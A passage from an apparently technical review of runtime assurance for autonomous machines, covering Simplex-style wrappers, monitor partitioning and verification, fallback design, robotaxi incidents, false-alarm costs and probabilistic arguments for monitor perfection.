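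System-Level Simplex, which Bak and colleagues published in 2009, moves the wrapper off the main processor. According to *S3A*, the fallback and the monitor run on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, while the unverified controller runs on the microprocessor. If Linux crashes, the FPGA continues to run. The controller cannot take processor time from the fallback or the monitor, or displace their data from a cache.

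The no-bypass rule then depends on wiring, which is easier to inspect than software. If the only cable to the motors comes from the FPGA, the microprocessor can reach them only through the FPGA. But the extra hardware adds weight, cost and power consumption, all of which are tightly limited on small drones.

### Restarting the whole computer

Abdi and colleagues use a single processor and accept that the operating system may fail. Their design relies on a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless software resets it in time. In each cycle, the verified fallback runs first and puts a safe command in the actuator's buffer. The unverified controller runs next, and the monitor replaces the safe command with the controller's command only if it approves the replacement. If the controller or the monitor fails, the safe command stays in the buffer. If the fallback doesn't finish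 on time, the watchdog restarts the computer, which reloads all its software from read-only memory.

Nothing controls the machine during a restart, and the actuators hold their last command. Jagtap and colleagues therefore make the monitor's test stricter. The monitor accepts a command only if the system will stay safe throughout one cycle followed by a restart, and will be in the recoverable set both after the cycle and after the restart.

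The restart therefore has to be fast. Jagtap and colleagues cut the restart time of an ordinary embedded board from seconds to less than 250 milliseconds by stripping down its start-up software. With a control cycle of 50 milliseconds, each command has to be safe for 0.3 seconds. In the second section, the same delay moved the faster drone's boundary from 37.5 to 46.8 metres from the fence. If the last command could stay in force for 5 seconds, the boundary would be 262.5 metres from the fence. Jagtap and colleagues warn that the recoverable set is empty for some combinations of machine and computer.

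Restarts also waste work, because interrupted tasks have to start again. Abdi and colleagues give an example with three tasks, which need 1, 2 and 4 units of processor time every 3, 8 and 22 units respectively. Normally, the third task finishes within 12 units. By their formula, a single restart can delay it to 29 units, past its deadline, even if the restart takes no time. They reduce the waste by letting a task that is nearly finished run to the end without interruption.

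The main weakness of both designs is that they assume a fault can stop the verified code but can't change its logic or output. Restarts therefore handle delay and starvation, but not corruption. The stray write that moved the fence would never trigger the watchdog, because the monitor would keep running on time with the wrong fence.

One response is to restart the computer periodically, even when nothing seems wrong. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) uses a separate unit with its own timer to trigger the restarts. The paper reports that a laboratory helicopter met its safety requirements under the attacks tested. The restarts limit how long corrupted software can run, but the machine still has to stay safe in the meantime.

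The designs differ in what the two sides share and therefore in what can still go wrong.

| Design | What the two sides share | A fault that can defeat the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Early Simplex | Processor and operating system | The operating system crashes |
| Hypervisor | Chip and hypervisor | A fault changes the chip's clock settings |
| Separate hardware | Typically sensors and power supply | The power supply fails |
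| Restart on one processor | Processor and operating system | A stray write changes the monitor's data |

### Where to draw the boundary

Engineers must first decide which code belongs on each side of the partition. Data preparation is usually the hardest part to place. Software around a neural network checks ranges, fills in missing values and rescales numbers, and the monitor needs some of the same work done. Doing this work once, on the unverified side, and sending the result to both would avoid duplication but make the monitor depend on unverified code.

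Suppose the preparation code fills gaps in the position signal by repeating the last valid value, which the network tolerates well. The drone is flying towards the fence at 8 metres per second when the signal drops out. Half a second later, the monitor overestimates the drone's distance from the fence by 4 metres. The monitor also cannot detect that the signal is missing, because the preparation code has hidden the gap.

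Fenn and colleagues point out that this arrangement leaves developers with two bad choices. They can accept a monitor no better assured than the function it checks, which defeats the purpose of the wrapper. Or they can raise everything inside the boundary, including the preparation code, to the monitor's standard, which is expensive.

A better boundary puts only the neural network on the unverified side, but then all the preparation code that the monitor relies on must meet the monitor's standard. Fenn and colleagues also describe splitting the preparation, so that a separate, verified function handles what safety depends on, such as validating the inputs, and the unverified side keeps routine steps such as rescaling. This keeps the verified part small, but the monitor and the network then work from different versions of the data, and engineers must make sure that both versions describe the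 same moment.

The rover prepares its lidar data on the safe side of the partition. The code discards points above the rover's height and reduces the rest to the distances ahead, to the left and to the right. The monitor and the network both use these distances. If this code had run on the other side, with the network, a bug that reported a blocked corridor as clear would have given both of them wrong distances.

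### Wrapping one module at a time

Robot software usually consists of several modules, and engineers can wrap each one separately with its own monitor and fallback. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) presents a programming framework for doing this. Desai and colleagues argue that a single wrapper around a large system needs a monitor and a fallback that are difficult or even impossible to design and verify.

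They divided the software of a surveillance drone into three wrapped modules:

- **Route planning:** the wrapper ensures that planned routes avoid all known obstacles.
- **Flight control:** the wrapper keeps the drone close enough to its route to avoid collisions.
- **Battery:** the wrapper lands the drone before it runs out of charge.

Each module has a simple job, so its check can be simple. The battery monitor subtracts the most charge the drone could use before the fallback takes over from the current charge. If the remainder is not enough to land from the drone's maximum height, the drone lands. Desai and colleagues prove that the combined system satisfies all three safety rules if each module satisfies its own and no two modules control the same output.

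Wrapping the flight controller slowed the drone. It flew a test course in 10 seconds with the unverified controller alone, but sometimes hit obstacles. It took 14 seconds with the wrapper and 24 seconds with the fallback alone.

Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight, about 1,500 kilometres, in a city with stationary, known obstacles and no wind. The unverified code was in control more than 96% of the time. A fallback took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had triggered the switch to the fallback, but the fallback had not run in time. The wrapper therefore failed in 34 of these 143 cases, or about one in four.

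The crashes came from the partition's timing. Each monitor runs once every Δ seconds and switches control to the fallback if any possible command could break a safety limit within 2Δ. One Δ covers the wait until the next check, and the other gives the fallback time to run. The proof assumes that every module runs on schedule, but the operating system in the simulation did not guarantee this. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, which seems likely, though they had not yet tested it.

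The generated program records which controller is active in a data structure that all the monitors share. If unverified code runs in the same memory, a stray write could change that record and return control to the unverified code.

The modules can also depend on one another, so when one switches to its fallback, another may have to switch too. Desai and colleagues leave this coordination for future work.

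### Does the compiled monitor match its specification?

A perfect partition is of little use if the monitor inside it contains a mistake. Engineers usually verify a monitor as a formula or a short specification, but the processor runs machine code compiled from it, and an error in translation can change what the monitor does.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors. Copilot translates a monitor's specification into the programming language C. A tool called CopilotVerifier checks each translation instead of proving that the translator is always right, just as a certifying algorithm lets users check each answer. Scott and colleagues built it in just under a year, whereas projects to verify whole compilers have tended to take teams many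 years.

The proof works by induction. In one example, a thermostat switches the heating according to the average of the last five temperatures. The tool first proves that the specification and the C program start with the same five values. It then proves that if the stored values match at one step, they also match at the next, and that both send the same signals to the heating. This second part consists of 44 small proofs, 30 of which show that the program never reads or writes outside its list of temperatures.

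CopilotVerifier found several bugs in Copilot, including memory errors. In one case, the function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for zero in the C program instead of the specified 0. A monitor that used this function could have behaved differently in flight from the version that engineers had analysed.

Scott and colleagues also applied the tool to a monitor that detects when an unmanned aircraft gets too close to another, and to monitors that NASA's Langley Research Center flew on drones. The Langley monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proof covered what these monitors compute but not how long they take. Measurements and randomized tests provided evidence that their time and memory use stayed within bounds.

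The proof also relies on Clang, which Scott and colleagues trust to compile the C program correctly. They turn off Clang's optimizations for the proof, although users may turn them on for the version that flies. They also assume that the functions that respond to the monitor's signals never change the monitor's memory, so the proof needs a partition to protect the monitor. The proof cannot show that the specification describes the right danger.

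### Software that cannot be split

Some software has no good place to separate verified from unverified code. In an old control program, navigation, control and communication may all read and write the same few thousand global variables. A monitor inserted into that program would depend on values that any other part could overwrite. Engineers could give each function its own memory, but in a large program this can amount to a rewrite. They would first have to find out which functions rely on which variables, and the people who knew may have left.

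A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands is easy to isolate as a whole, but it has no modules inside, so a wrapper cannot check a planned route or a list of obstacles. Fenn and colleagues class such a network, when nothing checks it, as a single-channel design, in which the network must meet every safety requirement by itself. They consider this unlikely to be acceptable when the safety requirements are moderate or higher.

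Engineers can often still wrap both kinds of software by leaving the old program or the network unchanged and putting a separate computer between it and the actuators. This computer needs its own trustworthy sensors, because it can't rely on anything the unverified software calculates. It can limit the steering angle to prevent a skid if it has a speed sensor, keep a vehicle inside a fence if it has satellite positioning, and brake for large obstacles if it has lidar. But it receives only the next command, so it has to act later than a wrapper that can check a whole plan.

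The outer edge also has to be accessible. In many machines, several computers send messages over a shared cable, and the motors respond to any correctly formatted message. Any of these computers can bypass a wrapper that only monitors the cable, so engineers have to give the motors a separate connection that only the wrapper can use. If the unverified software is sealed inside the motor unit, the power supply may be the only thing left to control. Cutting the power stops a slow warehouse robot but makes a drone in flight fall.

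## Is there a safe fallback, and room to use it?

When a monitor rejects a command, the wrapper has to send a different one. Detecting a danger therefore helps only if the machine has a safe alternative. A drone falls if its power is cut, so it needs a fallback that keeps it flying, and enough height, distance and charge to carry out that fallback.

### What different machines can fall back on

| Machine | Fallback | What must still work | How long it stays safe |
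|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | Brake and stand still | Brakes | Indefinitely, if nothing runs into it |
| Multirotor drone | Hover, then land | Motors, battery, motion sensors | While hovering, until the battery runs low |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circle over clear ground | Engine, control surfaces, sensors | Until the fuel runs low |
| Walking robot | Step into a stable stance, then crouch | Leg motors, balance sensors, power | Indefinitely, once it is sitting |
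| Spacecraft | Coast on a parking orbit | Thrusters, until it reaches the orbit | Until small disturbances push it off |

A rover has the easiest fallback because very little has to work for it to stop. Its builders can even fit spring-loaded brakes that close when the power fails, so that the rover also stops if its computer fails.

Circling takes more control than standing still. At 25 metres per second and a bank angle of 30 degrees, a fixed-wing aircraft flies a circle with a radius of about 110 metres in 28 seconds. If it only holds that bank angle in a wind of 5 metres per second, it drifts 140 metres downwind each lap, so the fallback has to measure the aircraft's position and steer against the wind. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a circle or an orbit is an exact curve, so the slightest disturbance moves the vehicle off it. Designers therefore need a controller that pulls the vehicle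 back, or a proof that a wider region around the curve is safe.

Cutting the power is the wrong emergency stop for a walking robot because the robot falls over. A robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above its feet topples like an inverted pendulum. Its lean roughly doubles every fifth of a second, so a lean of 2 degrees grows to about 30 degrees in less than a second. The fallback has to keep the robot balanced while it lowers itself, so somebody has to verify a balance controller, which is much harder than verifying a brake.

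A spacecraft approaching another can have a safe fallback that uses no fuel. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) simulates such an approach. In its model, some paths around the target close on themselves without any thrust. If the target circles the Earth at n radians per second, a craft x metres directly above it is on such a path when it drifts backwards at 2nx metres per second. With the paper's value of n, 0.001027, a craft 500 metres above the target has to drift backwards at 1.03 metres per second. It then circles the target every 102 minutes and never comes closer than 500 metres.

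### When pulling over does harm

Robotaxis have fallbacks too, and two incidents in San Francisco show how much a fallback's safety depends on the situation.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash, found that the car dragged her about 6 metres at 12 kilometres per hour (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but its software did not detect this because of a location error. She survived with severe injuries.

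Pulling over was the safety response. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes it as an attempt to reach a "Minimal Risk Condition", the industry's term for the state a vehicle should reach after a failure. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the software could respond to a collision by pulling out of traffic or staying where it was, depending on factors such as the impact's location and apparent severity. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and attempted to pull over.

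Each response is safe in some states and dangerous in others. Pulling over protects the passengers and following traffic, but it endangers anybody under the car. The state in the second section's theorem therefore has to include whether anybody is there, and the car could not reliably measure this. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that the pedestrian's legs were partly in view of a camera, but the software could not detect that the car was dragging her.

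Testing would probably not have found the problem. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the 950 recalled units had each driven 100 miles a day, there would be one such collision every three and a half months to three years. Cruise changed the software and reported that a car with the update would have stayed still.

### When stopping does harm

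Staying still isn't always safe either. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm its choice, and during the blackout these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

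The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, although this figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stationary cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

A rough calculation shows how such a queue can form. Suppose 20 staff serve 1,000 cars, and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 2,400 requests an hour. If each car normally sends one request an hour, about eight staff are busy at any time. Now suppose a blackout makes each moving car send ten requests an hour, and every car waits for its answer. With 240 cars moving, the requests already use up the staff's full capacity. The other 760 cars are standing still, each for about 19 minutes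 per request. (All these figures are invented. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car.)

Hundreds of cars can block a city if they all use the same fallback and stop at once. Checking that each car can stop safely by itself does not cover this risk. An earthquake could also make many cars stop at once, with much more at stake. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

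The obvious remedies for the two incidents conflict. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, a car should wait for remote confirmation before moving. This seems right for a rare event in which one car needs help. In the blackout, though, waiting for confirmation kept cars in the road. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo responded with an update that lets its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update reduces the demand on remote staff but gives the driving software more responsibility.

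### Safe from which states?

Brat and Pai recommend that developers verify that the fallback is correct and safe "from any viable system state" once the monitor has detected a violation. They also recommend that the fallback cover all foreseeable operating conditions and stay available when those conditions disable the main function. These are preliminary NASA recommendations for aircraft and aren't binding, but they address what went wrong with robotaxis in San Francisco. Cruise's fallback was unsafe with a person under the car, and the blackout left Waymo's cars needing help while making it scarce. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks.

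The meaning of "viable" determines how demanding the main recommendation is. In control theory, a state is viable if the machine has some way to stay safe from there. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres from an obstacle. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 25 metres, so braking cannot prevent a crash. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.9 seconds, in which the car covers 18 metres, so the state is viable, but only if the car can swerve.

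The theorem requires the fallback to be safe from every state in which the wrapper might call on it, and the monitor can keep the car out of all the others. A fallback that only brakes can therefore meet the requirement, though it would never pass on a strict reading. It leaves the car less room, because the monitor has to intervene at least 5 metres earlier than it would if the fallback could swerve.

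### Several fallbacks in a row

A designer can also prepare for the failure of the first fallback. Dunlap and colleagues describe four levels:

- **Plan A** is the main controller, which may be unverified.
- **Plan B** is a wrapper that corrects unsafe commands and hands control back as soon as it can.
- **Plan C** takes over if Plan B is not enough, if a fault undermines it, or if an operator wants to pause and investigate. It keeps control until a stated condition is met, for instance while the spacecraft waits on a parking orbit.
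- **Plan D** acts immediately to prevent the loss of the whole machine. In "sun safe mode", a spacecraft points its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth.

Each plan gives up more of the mission than the one before. Plan C keeps control for longer, which also avoids the rapid switching that appeared in one of the four Plan B designs that Dunlap and colleagues simulated.

The designs that simulate the fallback's path took 11 to 13 times as long to compute as the simplest design, even though they predicted only 5 seconds ahead. Five seconds is long enough to check a speed limit, but too short to check that a craft will reach a parking orbit that takes 102 minutes to complete.

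More fallbacks also mean more decisions about which one to use. A robotaxi might be designed to pull over if it can, and to stop in its lane only if it can't, because stopping there obstructs traffic. But if a pedestrian is under the car, stopping in the lane should come first. Somebody therefore has to verify how the system chooses between fallbacks, as well as the fallbacks themselves.

### Checking the fallback while the machine runs

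For some machines, nobody can prove in advance that a fallback works from every state where it might be needed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with a check during operation. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, computers that control physical machines.) Neither the main controller nor the program that plans the fallback needs to be verified. The monitor stores a sequence of commands that it has already found safe, and replaces it only with another sequence that passes the same check.

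Suppose a rover is moving at 2 metres per second towards a wall 5 metres away. It can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and its wrapper runs once a second.

1. The main controller requests "hold speed". The fallback planner extends this to "hold speed, brake, brake, stand still", which takes 4 metres. The monitor accepts the sequence, stores it and sends the first command.
2. A second later, the wall is 3 metres away and the stored sequence is "brake, brake, stand still". The main controller requests "hold speed" again. The planner's new sequence would take another 4 metres, so the monitor rejects it.
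3. The monitor sends the first command from the stored sequence, "brake". If it accepts nothing new after that, the rover stops 1 metre from the wall.

Mehmood and colleagues call a sequence of commands permanently safe if the machine stays safe while carrying it out and then repeating the last command forever. They prove that a machine that starts with such a sequence stays safe. Whatever remains of the sequence after each step is still permanently safe, and the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence. The machine therefore stays safe even if both programs send nonsense, or if the planner crashes and sends nothing.

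This proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every new sequence. A second theorem therefore states that the wrapper never overrides the main controller if each of the controller's commands leaves some safe continuation, the planner always finds one, and the monitor accepts every permanently safe sequence.

The first case study simulates robots that start on a circle and cross to the opposite side. Mehmood and colleagues deliberately weakened the planners by cutting their calculations short. In a run with 12 robots, the monitor rejected the proposed sequence ten times and used the stored one instead. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7. In a separate test with seven robots, the monitor took at most about 2 milliseconds on a laptop to allow for errors in the measurements or the motion.

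As the paper describes it, the check in this study has a gap. The robots coast in straight lines after the last command, and the monitor tests whether they will stay safe only by checking whether the lines ahead of them cross. Two robots travelling the same way on parallel lines 1 unit apart pass this test. If the one behind is faster, it overtakes the other at a distance of 1 unit, much closer than the limit allows. The gap may never have mattered in the study, because its fallback sends the robots outwards in different directions. But the method relies entirely on the check, so a mistake in the check invalidates the proof.

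The second case study uses simulated F-16s that fly towards the centre of a circle. Its fallback planner uses neural networks that compress the very large lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have mostly analysed ACAS Xu with two aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues used it with up to 15. The final test is sounder here because each sequence must end with the aircraft nearly level and every pair moving apart, and two aircraft moving apart in straight lines at constant speed never come closer again.

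| Aircraft | Smallest distance, networks alone | Smallest distance, with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

The monitor enforced a distance of 1,500 feet between aircraft. With four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the aircraft took much wider detours under the networks alone. With 15, the aircraft flew in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

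Simulation speed is a problem for the largest case, which has 15 aircraft. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor simulated all 15 in turn, it could cover only about 7 seconds of flight in the 2 seconds between decisions. The aircraft start 90,000 feet apart and need almost a minute to reach the centre, so checking a sequence that takes them past each other could easily take 15 seconds. A late result isn't dangerous, because the aircraft keep following the stored sequence, but that sequence initially has them flying in circles, so they wouldn't get across. Faster code or more processors would help.

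The stored commands also don't react to anything that happens after the check. If a robot's true speed differs from the measured speed by 0.1 metres per second, its position is off by 1 metre after 10 seconds and 6 metres after a minute. A conventional fallback measures and corrects such errors. Black-Box Simplex therefore seems best suited to machines that can reach a safe resting state within seconds, or whose motion can be predicted very accurately.

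### How much room does the wrapper need?

Even with a sound fallback, a wrapper works poorly if the machine normally operates close to the limit. Suppose a car follows another on a motorway, both at 30 metres per second. The wrapper is designed for a car in front that could brake at 8 metres per second squared and a following car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6. The following car travels 15 metres before it brakes and 75 while braking, and the car in front stops in about 56, so the wrapper requires a gap of about 34 metres.

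Many drivers leave a gap of about one second, or 30 metres, to the car in front. A wrapped car in that traffic would keep braking to widen the gap, and another driver would soon pull into it. The wrapped car does need the larger gap to stop safely if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The wrapper has to guard against that case, but normal traffic relies on it not happening.

Measurement noise requires even more room. Suppose each distance reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the monitor intervenes whenever a reading falls below its limit. A vehicle that stays at a safe distance will still sometimes trigger an intervention. The table assumes ten checks a second and normally distributed errors that are independent between checks.

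| Distance kept beyond the monitor's limit | Chance that a check fails wrongly | Average time between nuisance interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 16% | 0.6 seconds |
| 1 m | 2.3% | 4 seconds |
| 1.5 m | 0.13% | 74 seconds |
| 2 m | 1 in 32,000 | 53 minutes |
| 2.5 m | 1 in 3.5 million | 97 hours |

Increasing the room from 2 to 2.5 metres makes nuisance interventions about 110 times rarer. A warehouse robot can often spare the extra distance. A drone that has to inspect a wall up close may not be able to, in which case its wrapper would push it away from the wall every few seconds.

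### What false alarms cost

As with the detectors of unfamiliar images, even a tiny error rate can cause frequent false alarms. At ten checks a second and one false alarm per 100,000 checks, a vehicle would have a nuisance intervention every 10,000 seconds on average, or about 2.8 hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would have one every 10 seconds.

Real dangers are much rarer than false alarms. If one arises every 1,000 hours and the monitor catches all of them, it makes 360 unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. For half of its interventions to be necessary, it could raise no more than one false alarm in 36 million checks.

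Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on what the fallback does. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift, whose doors should never fail to detect a person. If the doors reopen needlessly, people can take the stairs. Brat and Pai likewise say that a more safety-critical monitor may have to raise more false alarms. But this reasoning works only when the fallback is nearly harmless. Hobbs and colleagues also cite a pilot who thought that a single false pull-up by the F-16's Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

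On the road, an unnecessary intervention can itself cause a crash. In August 2024, Cruise recalled the software of 1,194 robotaxis (Cruise, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2024). According to a recall summary, *Software may cause unexpected braking*, the cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, which could cause a rear-end collision.

Developers therefore have good reasons to suppress false alarms, but suppressing them can be worse. On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

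The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber told the investigators it had introduced this "action suppression" because false alarms might otherwise trigger extreme manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software was designed to brake at full force only if that could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

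Uber had also set the car to turn off the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. That left the operator as the only fallback, and she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

Braking at 7 metres per second squared during the second when braking was suppressed would have cut the impact speed by about 25 kilometres per hour. At the car's speed, that one-second pause also used up about 19 metres of road. Better measurements or a lower speed would have reduced false alarms or made them less dangerous without using up the room needed to brake.

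## How much assurance does a wrapper add, and what do certifiers accept?

Suppose a drone's network issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the wrapper's monitor misses one such command in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one accident in a million hours, so the wrapper seems to make the drone a thousand times safer.

The multiplication is valid only if the monitor's misses are independent of the network's failures. If 10% of the network's failures have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, such as a wrong satellite position that both rely on, those failures alone produce one accident every 10,000 hours. The other 90% add less than 1% to that rate.

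A better monitor barely increases the average time between accidents. The table compares two monitors, one a thousand times better than the other.

| Share of the network's failures that also blind the monitor | Monitor otherwise misses 1 in 1,000 | Monitor otherwise misses 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million hours | 1 billion hours |
| 0.1% | 500,000 hours | 1 million hours |
| 1% | 91,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
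| 10% | 9,900 hours | 10,000 hours |

Measuring that share is impractical. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%, engineers would have to observe about 3,000 network failures, none of them shared. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that would take three million flight hours.

### Why separately written programs fail together

A function and its monitor may still fail on the same inputs even if different people write them. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification. They ran the programs on a million test inputs and found that several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

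*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that two programs with no shared code can fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest, because some situations are harder than others. Imagine two such programs that each fail in one situation in 1,000. If all situations are equally hard, both programs fail together in one situation in a million. But suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each program fails, independently of the other, in 10% of those and never elsewhere. Then they fail together in 1% × 10% × 10% of situations, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

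In general, the probability that both programs fail is pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB), where pA and pB are the two programs' average failure probabilities, and θA and θB are their failure probabilities in a particular situation. The covariance term measures how much the situations that are hard for one program are also hard for the other. In the example, it contributes 99 of the 100 joint failures per million situations. For real systems, engineers typically don't know this term and can't easily estimate it.

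Diversity still helps, since in the example two programs fail together a tenth as often as a single program fails. Littlewood and Rushby note that the diverse software in Airbus flight controls had apparently suffered no critical failure in very long service. They also cite a 2008 accident in which an A330's software mishandled spikes in the data on its angle to the airflow. That software had no diverse backup, so sensor processing was a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design.

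### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby solve this by multiplying by a different number. Their approach came out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its developers had to show that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that engineers might plausibly claim its design has no faults.

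Littlewood and Rushby call a monitor perfect if it will never fail, however long it is in use. (They leave out hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better.) Let pA be the probability that the function fails on a given occasion, and pB the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. An accident requires the function to fail and the monitor to miss the failure.
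2. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so an accident also requires the monitor to be imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect monitor misses every failure of the function.
4. The monitor's design was already perfect or imperfect before this occasion arose. If pA and pB are known, the monitor's imperfection therefore gives no information about whether the function will fail this time, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

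The probability of an accident is therefore at most pA × pB. If the function fails on one occasion in 1,000 and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000.

The fourth step works because whether a monitor is perfect can't depend on how hard the situation is. It doesn't work for two ordinary failure probabilities, because a monitor can be more likely to fail in a hard situation. The third step assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure of the function, so it covers every way the monitor's misses might coincide with those failures.

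The result is an average over all the monitors the same developers might have produced, but any one monitor is either perfect or not. In the worst case, a fleet with this monitor has a 99% chance of never having such an accident and a 1% chance of having them as often as it would without a wrapper. A larger fleet doesn't average out this risk, because every vehicle has the same monitor.

The bound strongly favours simple monitors. A learned detector that catches 99.9% of failures is certainly imperfect, so pB is 1 and the bound is no lower than the failure probability of the function alone. The detector may still prevent many accidents, but engineers can claim credit for that only if they estimate how often its misses coincide with the function's failures. A monitor of a few dozen lines, with a proof that the code meets its specification, might be perfect, so its pB can be below 1.

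### How can anyone justify the second number?

Engineers can measure pA by testing. If the function handles 3,000 randomly chosen situations without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. They need 30,000 tests without a failure to have the same confidence in a rate below one in 10,000, which Littlewood and Rushby consider about the limit of what is feasible. Each situation must be as likely to appear in the tests as in real use, and someone must be able to tell whether each result is right.

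No number of tests can show that a monitor is perfect, so assessors have to judge pB from evidence such as a formal specification, a proof that the code meets it, and a clean test record. They also have to allow for errors in the specification or the proof tools, and for anything the analysis left out, such as the sensors.

Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible. They cite the good safety record of aircraft software developed to the strictest levels, which they interpret as evidence that much of it may be perfect. But they concede that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities and that they have little idea what values assessors would reach.

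Doubts about the two numbers can also share a source. If the function fails in a test because its developers misunderstood a safety requirement, assessors have reason to worry about a monitor written from the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a third number, C, which gives the bound C + (1 − C) × PA × PB, where PA and PB are now the assessors' estimates.

With C at one in 100,000, PA at one in 1,000 and PB at one in 100, the bound is about two in 100,000. Reducing PA and PB to one in 10,000 each brings their product to one in 100 million, but the bound stays just above one in 100,000 because C has not changed. British guidance for nuclear systems recommends that assessors accept no claim lower than one in 100,000 for failures with a common cause.

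Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, also address assessors' uncertainty. They show that an assessor can multiply the two claimed limits and add the doubts about them, without assuming that the doubts are independent. For example, an assessor who is 95% sure that pA is below one in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same limit for pB, can be 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The two claims have a 5% and a 10% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 15%.

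The rule sets no limit on how bad the system might be in the remaining 15% of cases. It therefore cannot supply the single overall failure probability that a certifier may want. (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explore a weaker requirement than perfection, which they call "quasi-perfect".)

### Perfect monitoring of the wrong thing

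A monitor can meet its specification and still make matters worse. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were fighting a series of stalls on 12 May 1997. The aircraft had a monitor to detect faults in its data bus, the shared connection between its computers. The monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of a bus fault. The stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the bus, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while when they badly needed them.

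Perfection refers only to the property the designers chose to monitor. How well that property matches the real danger varies from one situation to another, so Littlewood and Rushby treat the match as a matter of reliability. A very low pB adds little assurance if the match is poor.

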